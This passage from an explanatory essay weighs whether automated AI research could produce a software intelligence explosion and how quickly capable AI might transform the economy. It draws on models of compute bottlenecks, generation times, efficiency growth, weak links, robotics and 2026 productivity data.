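Better software wouldn't remove this second bottleneck. An improvement that lets a company run a given test on half the chips also lets it train a more advanced model on the chips it has, which then needs more demanding tests. Researchers could avoid the problem if small experiments predicted the results of large ones. They sometimes do, and Chan and colleagues think more research could improve these predictions.

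Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They lacked figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This is a particular problem for the frontier version, because it implies that the number of large tests companies could run never changed. The estimated elasticity of −0.10 is also impossible in their model, which doesn't allow negative values, although it is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

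Even if chips become a bottleneck, progress could speed up a great deal first. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a standard formula in which unlimited AI labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast. That formula assumes an elasticity of about 0.83. With an elasticity of 0.5, and labour and computing power equally important at the start, the same kind of formula would give only a twofold speed-up. The compute objection is therefore serious, but nobody has the data to say whether a compute bottleneck would stop an explosion early, late or not at all.

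### Tasks that only people can do

Calculations based on r usually assume that AI does all the research. If people still had to do some of it, their work could delay everything else.

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, published in World Commerce Review, presents a model in which automating 13% of tasks is enough for explosive growth. This low threshold assumes that tasks only people can do never become a bottleneck. The article describes such bottlenecks as important, but also shows that automating new tasks fast enough can make up for them.

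Tadepalli applies this idea to AI research and separates two kinds of progress:

- **Capability** is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
- **Efficiency** is how much work AI gets done per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do.

The usual models combine the number of researchers and their ability into a single quantity, which implies that enough beginners could replace any expert. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In the new model, extra copies of an AI can't do a task that is beyond the ability of one copy.

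If people must do some tasks, there is a ceiling on how much research a company can do, even with unlimited AI labour:

ceiling = L / (human-only share)^(1 / (1 − σ))

Here L is the number of human researchers, and σ (sigma) measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. At σ = 0, extra work on one task can't make up for a shortfall on another at all. Tadepalli's main estimate of σ is 0.61.

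| Share of tasks only people can do | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times L | 6 times L |
| 10% | 10 times L | 370 times L |
| 1% | 100 times L | 130,000 times L |

This is why an explosion in Tadepalli's model doesn't require full automation. People always have some tasks left, but the ceiling keeps rising as their share of the tasks shrinks, and whether an explosion happens depends on how fast it rises.

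A high ceiling only helps if there is enough AI labour to reach it. If AI learned to do more tasks but never became more efficient, a company would have to spread the same AI workforce over more work. An explosion therefore requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, and very fast progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other.

### How close the two conditions are

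Tadepalli calculates a separate version of r for each kind of progress, and both must exceed 1. For efficiency, it is the growth of AI efficiency divided by the growth of research effort:

efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

These continuous growth rates mean that, each year, the computing power AI needs for the same work falls by a factor of about 2.5, while the number of research staff grows by a factor of about 2.4.

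For capability, nobody has a full list of research tasks to count, so Tadepalli uses METR's 50% time horizons. The calculation has four steps:

1. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate of 1.93 a year.
2. About 46% of that growth came from better software and the rest from more computing power, which an explosion on fixed chips wouldn't have.
3. In METR's tests, long tasks become rarer at a rate which implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do.
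4. Together with the formula for the ceiling, this gives capability returns of 3.45.

Each doubling of research effort would therefore raise the ceiling about 11-fold, but make AI only about 2.1 times as efficient. Efficiency returns are only just high enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration, and would be too low if they were 7% lower.

All the inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew them at random 200,000 times from ranges based on the published evidence.

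| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both fast enough, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Only capability fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency fast enough | 7% |
| Neither fast enough | 7% |

The 49% is how often the conditions hold across a range of plausible inputs, if the model is right. Tadepalli explains that it is not the probability of an explosion. The finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is more reliable, since efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations.

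The high figure for capability returns is uncertain, partly because only 15 of the tasks behind the estimate took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5. Using the pessimistic end of the range for either task lengths or σ would leave capability returns above 1, but using both would lower them to about 0.5. The calculation also assumes that AI can do any research task shorter than its time horizon. Greenblatt found that horizons were far shorter on work that is hard to check, which probably includes the research tasks that people will hand over to AI last.

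The model also leaves out the main objection about chips, because it counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not what they need to test ideas and train new models. Tadepalli does consider counting the computing power for experiments as a research input. Research effort would then have grown at 1.15 a year instead of 0.86, which would lower efficiency returns to 0.8, below the threshold.

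The model leaves out other factors that could make an explosion more likely. If AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would count this only as doing the same task more efficiently. It also can't describe what happens if people have no tasks left.

### How quickly a new generation can arrive

When r is above 1, the standard equation has the strange consequence that software quality becomes infinite in a finite time. In the earlier example, where r is 1.5, the first ten doublings take 35 months and all the later ones together take less than another year, so quality would become infinite within four years.

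Nobody expects that to happen. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains that the equation wrongly assumes each improvement helps with the next one instantly. In practice, AI has to find an improvement and the company has to build it into a system before that system can start looking for the next one. Ord calls the time one such cycle takes the *generation time*.

If every generation takes at least three months, there can be only four a year. Each could be a thousand times better than the last, but four finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one. Ord proves that growth towards infinity in a finite time requires two things: quality must keep rising without limit, and the generation times must add up to a finite total:

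T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … < ∞

For example, generations that take two years, one year, six months and so on never add up to more than four years, however many there are. For the total to stay finite, the generation time must approach zero fast enough. If the generations took 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on, each would be shorter than the last, but the total would still grow without limit.

That condition is very hard to meet. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. Companies can improve a model faster by training it further instead of starting again. Eth and Davidson also considered AI that makes each training run quicker than the last. But Ord expects every such method to reach a minimum time eventually.

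This also makes very fast but finite progress harder. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the ninth doubling of software efficiency takes little more than two weeks. If training still took three months, each new model would have to deliver roughly six doublings at once to keep up. That isn't impossible, but the equation gives no reason to expect it.

Ord thinks an explosion would probably go through three phases. Progress would accelerate while AI shortened the generation time, continue at a steady but much faster rate once that time stopped falling, and level off as software approached its limits. Even a steady speedup could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and never accelerated it further, the world would still get ten years of progress every year.

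Ord also shows that whether growth heads for infinity depends on how the loop behaves at every later level of ability, which limits what an estimate of r can tell us. A value of 1.2 today is evidence for an explosion, but r could fall below 1 a few doublings later, and a value of 0.9 could rise above 1.

### How fast AI is becoming more efficient

Efficiency has the narrowest margin in Tadepalli's model, and estimates of how fast it improves vary widely. Tadepalli combines four of them to get the 2.5-fold yearly gain.

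Two other estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many tests into one scale of ability to compare models from different years. Chan and colleagues take from this work an estimate that training efficiency doubles about every 4.5 months, or grows a little over sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the gain at 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

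The last column below shows the efficiency returns each estimate would imply if research effort grew at Tadepalli's rate.

| What the estimate measures | Yearly gain | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods that help equally at any scale | 1.1 times | 0.1 |
| Training for image recognition | 2.5 times | 1.1 |
| Training language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.2 |
| Running models at a fixed score on a science test | 3.2 times | 1.4 |
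| Training to a fixed general ability (Ho and colleagues) | 6.3 times | 2.1 |
| Training to catch up with earlier models (MIRI) | 16–60 times | 3.2–4.8 |

Someone could therefore make an explosion look either impossible or almost certain by choosing which estimate to use. The estimate for running efficiency is the most relevant, because running efficiency determines how many AI researchers can run on a fixed stock of chips, but it is based on a small group of open models over a short period.

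MIRI's estimate is probably much too high for this purpose. It compares models that reached a level of ability early with later models that matched them using as little computing power as possible. The early models may have used much more computing power than necessary, and matching an ability that someone has already demonstrated is easier than creating a new one.

The lowest estimate is probably too low because it excludes every method whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. Such methods would still help a company that already had a huge stock of chips.

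Recent evidence from Anthropic favours the higher estimates, but only weakly. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in AI's abilities in recent years. Kaplan adds that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that outside estimates of this number have typically been too high.

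If outsiders thought Anthropic used more computing power than it did, they underestimated how much its software contributed. But correcting this raises the estimated rate of software progress only if they overestimated computing power by a larger factor each year. If they had always guessed twice the true amount, their estimates of yearly progress would still be right. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which supports the objection that AI researchers would need more chips.

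### Whether the acceleration has started

METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because of AI, which might look like the start of an explosion. Anthropic wrote in an investor filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already met that threshold, and that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

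The main uncertainty is whether the speedup would compound. AI could double the speed of research even if r were well below 1, because handing tasks to AI would give the workforce a one-time increase. Progress would then slow as ideas got harder to find, unless the company kept adding chips and staff.

AI companies are still adding both, so a faster pace alone can't show whether the acceleration would sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* breaks the feedback into separate effects that researchers can estimate one at a time. Two of the paper's authors say in a note for METR that the most uncertain effect is the extent to which better models speed up the discovery of better algorithms.

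### Which data would settle most

Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove only 24%. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates of efficiency progress produced an explosion, but 85% of those with the fastest fifth did.

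AI companies could supply much of this evidence by reporting how much computing power they need each year to train and run models of the same ability. Anthropic and OpenAI have recently published *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its initial training. If they also published the computing power used for each result, outsiders could calculate training efficiency, but they would still need separate figures for the efficiency of running the models.

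The 45% applies only within a model that ignores the computing power needed for experiments, so data on experiments may be just as valuable. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its computing power. Ord also wants companies to report their generation times, since these limit how fast the loop can run.

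Past data can't easily separate the effects of researchers and chips because companies added both at once, so Ho and Whitfill argue for experiments. A company could, for example, give similar teams the same AI researchers but different amounts of computing power for their tests. If a team with a tenth of the chips made nearly as much progress as the others, the case for a software explosion would be much stronger. If it made about a tenth as much, adding millions of AI researchers probably wouldn't help for long.

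## Whether capable AI transforms the economy, and how soon

AI could become able to do most jobs, or all of AI research, years before it counts as transformative by Karnofsky's short definition, which requires society to change. If the gap is two or three years, a forecast of AGI is nearly a forecast of transformative AI, but a gap of forty years would call for very different plans for the two milestones.

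People who expect a long gap between capable AI and economic transformation point to how slowly earlier technologies spread and to the work that AI still can't do. Those who expect a short gap think capable AI will help remove both obstacles.

### Why electric factories took forty years

Electric motors existed by the 1880s, but factories didn't become much more productive until the 1920s, according to Velikov's *AI as Normal Technology*, a summary of the debate. A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that drove all the machines through shafts and belts. The technology publisher O'Reilly says early attempts to electrify such factories brought little advantage. The large gains came once owners gave each machine its own motor and redesigned the building to suit the work.

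Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread in much the same way. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they describe four stages, each with its own speed limit:

1. Researchers make a more capable model.
2. Companies turn it into useful products.
3. People learn what the products are good for and change how they work.
4. Organisations restructure and governments change laws.

A better model directly speeds up only the first stage. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that software companies can now offer a new ability to hundreds of millions of people at once, but they argue that "deployment is not diffusion". Nearly a year after ChatGPT began offering models that reason before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. In an American survey, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in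 2024.

The ChatGPT example also shows that some barriers can be removed quickly. When GPT-5 began to choose the reasoning model automatically, people used it far more, although they hadn't learned anything new. Laws and institutions are harder to redesign. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They also argue that some gains cancel out. If AI helps both sides in a lawsuit write more, for example, they may produce far more paper without settling the case any sooner.

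They don't think self-improving AI would do much to change this, because most of the obstacles lie outside the AI. But they admit in a footnote that such AI would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong.

### When half the work becomes free

Even if every firm adopted AI at once, the work that only people could do might hold back total output. A restaurant with unlimited free cooking can still serve only as many meals as its waiters can carry. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks "weak links" and give a formula for what happens when some work becomes free and unlimited:

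output multiplier = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of GDP that the free work used to account for. As in Tadepalli's model of AI research, σ measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for too little of another.

If half of all work becomes free, 1 / (1 − s) is 2. Output then doubles if σ is 0.5, but rises by only about 35% if σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. They calculate that unlimited free software would add at most about 2% to American GDP if σ is 0.5 or lower, because software is about 2% of the economy. Unlimited free cognitive work of every kind, which they estimate is a third of GDP, would add less than 20% if σ is 0.3.

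These figures seem low partly because the formula assumes that the rest of the economy doesn't change, so the people whose work became free produce nothing. If labour were the only input, and these people all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, twice as much of the remaining work would get done. Output would then be twice as high as the formula implies.

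| σ | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they all change jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 2 times |
| 0.3 | 1.35 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 0.75 | 8 times | 16 times |

The real effect is probably between the two columns, since an accountant can't become an electrician in a week. If σ is 0.5 or less and the other half of the work continues at its old pace, output at most doubles. That would be an enormous change, but the growth would stop unless AI learned to do more of the remaining work.

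Jones and Tonetti therefore also model an economy in which automation spreads and helps produce new ideas, which lead to further automation. They consider two extreme cases. If AI continues the automation of the past 70 years, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than if growth had stayed constant. If AI makes every kind of machine improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10%, Nadella's threshold, by 2040. In the model, incomes then become infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people.

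The historical estimates behind these projections are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when firms had automated them, which they call a "heroic measurement". Their main estimate is that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers since 1950. If the rate of automation ChatGPT estimated was twice the true rate, that minimum drops to 0.1 points.

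The future may also differ from both cases. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) cites a version of the fast case in which growth reaches 13% by 2040, but predicts at least 30%, mainly on the grounds that automation will happen earlier than Jones thinks. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to how seriously each group takes weak links.

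Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's view that AI "will likely be the most transformative technology of the modern era". He also warns, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), that weak links could delay AI's benefits and bring its dangers sooner. An AI that was superhuman only at software might add little to GDP, but a criminal could use it to break into the financial system. This supports Kokotajlo's argument that growth figures can be a late warning.

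### Why capable AI might spread faster

An AI that could do most office work might help a firm reorganise around it, which an electric motor could not do for a factory. It might study how the firm operates, write software to connect its old systems, and train the staff. New firms could also build themselves around AI from the start and take customers from slower rivals. These changes would shorten the stages of adoption that depend on learning and reorganisation, but would do much less to remove legal barriers such as a requirement for a human signature.

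The AI industry could move faster still. Cotra expects it to automate its own work within a couple of years of becoming able to. By then, she writes in Planned Obsolescence, its supply chain will already be full of earlier AI systems, so companies could fit the newest models into existing workflows. In the earlier example, an AI industry that doubled every year pushed world growth past 10% in the fourth year.

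Some people think automating AI research would be enough by itself to transform the economy. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) quotes the claim that automated AI engineers would solve "all the remaining bottlenecks to fully automating everything", including robotics. Trammell and Korinek conclude more cautiously that automating research and development would speed up an economic transformation, but may not cause one unless machines can also do the production.

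### How industries could speed each other up

In a later paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), the same four economists answer that question by modeling an economy with two kinds of feedback. In the technological loop, better chips let companies run more AI researchers, who design better software and better chips. In the economic loop, AI raises output, and firms spend part of the extra money on more chips and research.

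Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The economists explain in World Commerce Review that every dollar spent on running AI must eventually produce more than a dollar of output. "Explosive" here means the growth rate keeps rising, whereas Davidson used the word in 2021 for any growth above 30%.

Using AI to automate a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in making final goods, because chip research has had much weaker diminishing returns. Automating 8% of tasks in every industry would double long-run growth, and automating 13% would make growth explosive.

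In one simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the work elsewhere, output becomes infinite within six years. That simulation leaves out weak links. When they are included, each extra AI worker adds less as AI workers become plentiful, because the tasks that people do limit output.

AI can still overcome this if it keeps learning new tasks fast enough. In an economy that needs all tasks in fixed proportions, the ceiling on output rises as people's share of the tasks shrinks, just as Tadepalli's ceiling on research does. If that share falls from 50% to 45% in a year, the ceiling rises by 11%, but a fall from 10% to 5% doubles it. This acceleration helps explain how Jones and Tonetti can expect slow growth for decades and still get an explosion in their fast case.

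An economy could also be on an explosive path for a long time before anyone noticed. Jones and Tonetti give a simple equation for explosive growth, which implies that

growth after t years = g / (1 − (Φ − 1) × g × t)

where g is the growth rate at the start and Φ (phi) is the strength of the feedback. Growth is explosive if Φ is above 1. The table starts from growth of 3% a year.

| Φ | Growth after 10 years | Years until 10% growth | Years until 30% growth |
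|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.1% | 233 | 300 |
| 1.5 | 3.5% | 47 | 60 |
| 2 | 4.3% | 23 | 30 |
| 3 | 7.5% | 12 | 15 |

With a Φ of 1.5, the first ten years would probably look like just a good decade in the data. Weak links can make the wait longer. In Jones and Tonetti's fast case, Φ is about 2 and the equation gives infinite income after 23 years, but their full simulation takes about 40.

Davidson and colleagues say their results show what is possible. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that feedback loops outside software might take five to 20 years, compared with a few months for the software loop. Economists take the subject much more seriously than they used to. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and technology leaders, including over a dozen Nobel laureates, signed a statement calling on people to "act now to understand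 the economics of transformative AI".

### Robots, know-how and profit

Much of the remaining disagreement is about physical work. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots and self-driving cars, debate when AI will be self-sufficient, or able to carry on without people. Cotra still thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

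Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are of little use mainly because the AI controlling them isn't good enough, and AI is improving fast. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, because human hands have an excellent sense of touch and a human body can work for decades, while a robot may need repairs after a few days. He recalls visiting a company whose delivery robots seemed ready to be everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but its robots still weren't everywhere, although he knew of no major breakthrough they had needed.

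Lee expects that going from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots will take 10 to 20 years. This isn't especially pessimistic, because even if companies made 10,000 useful humanoids this year, doubled production every year and none wore out, the total would pass 10 million in the tenth year, 100 million in the fourteenth and a billion in the seventeenth. Cotra's ten years would be enough if AI needed millions of robots and today's counted as useful, but too short if it needed hundreds of millions.

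**Know-how.** Lee suspects that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Thousands of workers know things nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is valuable, and that a clever enough AI could rediscover the rest by trial and error.

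Lee doubts that chip factories would run much faster without people, since they have presumably automated most routine tasks already. Cotra replies that the chipmaker TSMC isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects from AI companies, so there will be strong pressure to build more factories. Their interviewer, Clara Collier, points out that a shortage of trained staff makes this difficult. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but thinks what's in short supply may be the experts' unwritten knowledge, which is also the hardest part to automate.

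Lee expects companies to automate 95–99% of a job and hire someone for the rest, because a person who loads boxes costs less than a robot that can do everything. A mine in Chile, for example, might need somebody on site for the occasional task its machines can't do. This is a good argument against early self-sufficiency, which requires AI to operate without any people, but a weaker one against rapid growth. Even in an economy that needed all tasks in fixed proportions, output could still grow a hundredfold if people did only 1% of the tasks. Lee could therefore be right about self-sufficient AI even if transformative AI, by Karnofsky's short definition, arrived decades earlier.

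### Adoption and productivity in 2026

Many people now use AI at work, but fewer have reorganised their work around it. Nielsen's *AI Use in the Real World* reports a survey from early 2026 in which 43% of American workers said they used AI in their jobs. According to Exponential View (2026), most firms' adoption was still shallow. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson gave a similar account in Fortune (2026), but also described a small group of "power users" whose AI agents finish in hours what used to take weeks.

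Brynjolfsson estimates that American productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, and thinks the economy is moving from an investment phase, in which firms spend heavily on AI and reorganise, to a "harvest phase", in which the spending pays off. He cautions that confirming a trend will take several more periods of strong growth. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas at first found clear gains only in studies of particular tasks and workers. He changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the national figures, which he thinks show the first signs of gains from AI.

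However, Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* argues that AI has mostly raised demand so far, as companies build data centres and people spend more because their shares have gone up. In Morningstar's view, AI's productivity boost is "probably yet to ramp up". Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it.

One year of good growth isn't enough to tell which side is right. Growth of 2.7% would fit both a slow spread like that of electricity and the early years of most of the explosive paths in the table above. The next few years should be more informative, because the forecasts start to differ. Jones and Tonetti's fast case has growth above 6% by 2030, while their slow case has it barely above today's rate. Narayanan and Kapoor say 2027 will be much like 2025. They are also working on a warning system to detect when AI agents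 become capable enough to transform particular fields, and they accept that agents this capable would be a much harder test of their theory.

Cotra and Lee would both watch how many humanoid robots companies make and how good they are. Lee cares most about cost and ease of repair, and says a rapid rise in numbers would suggest he is wrong, even if the robots had clumsy hands. Cotra would expect later dates if general-purpose robotics stagnated. She also wants somebody to map the whole AI supply chain and count the people it can't do without. She guesses there are tens of millions today, and that number should soon start to fall if she is right about the next ten years.
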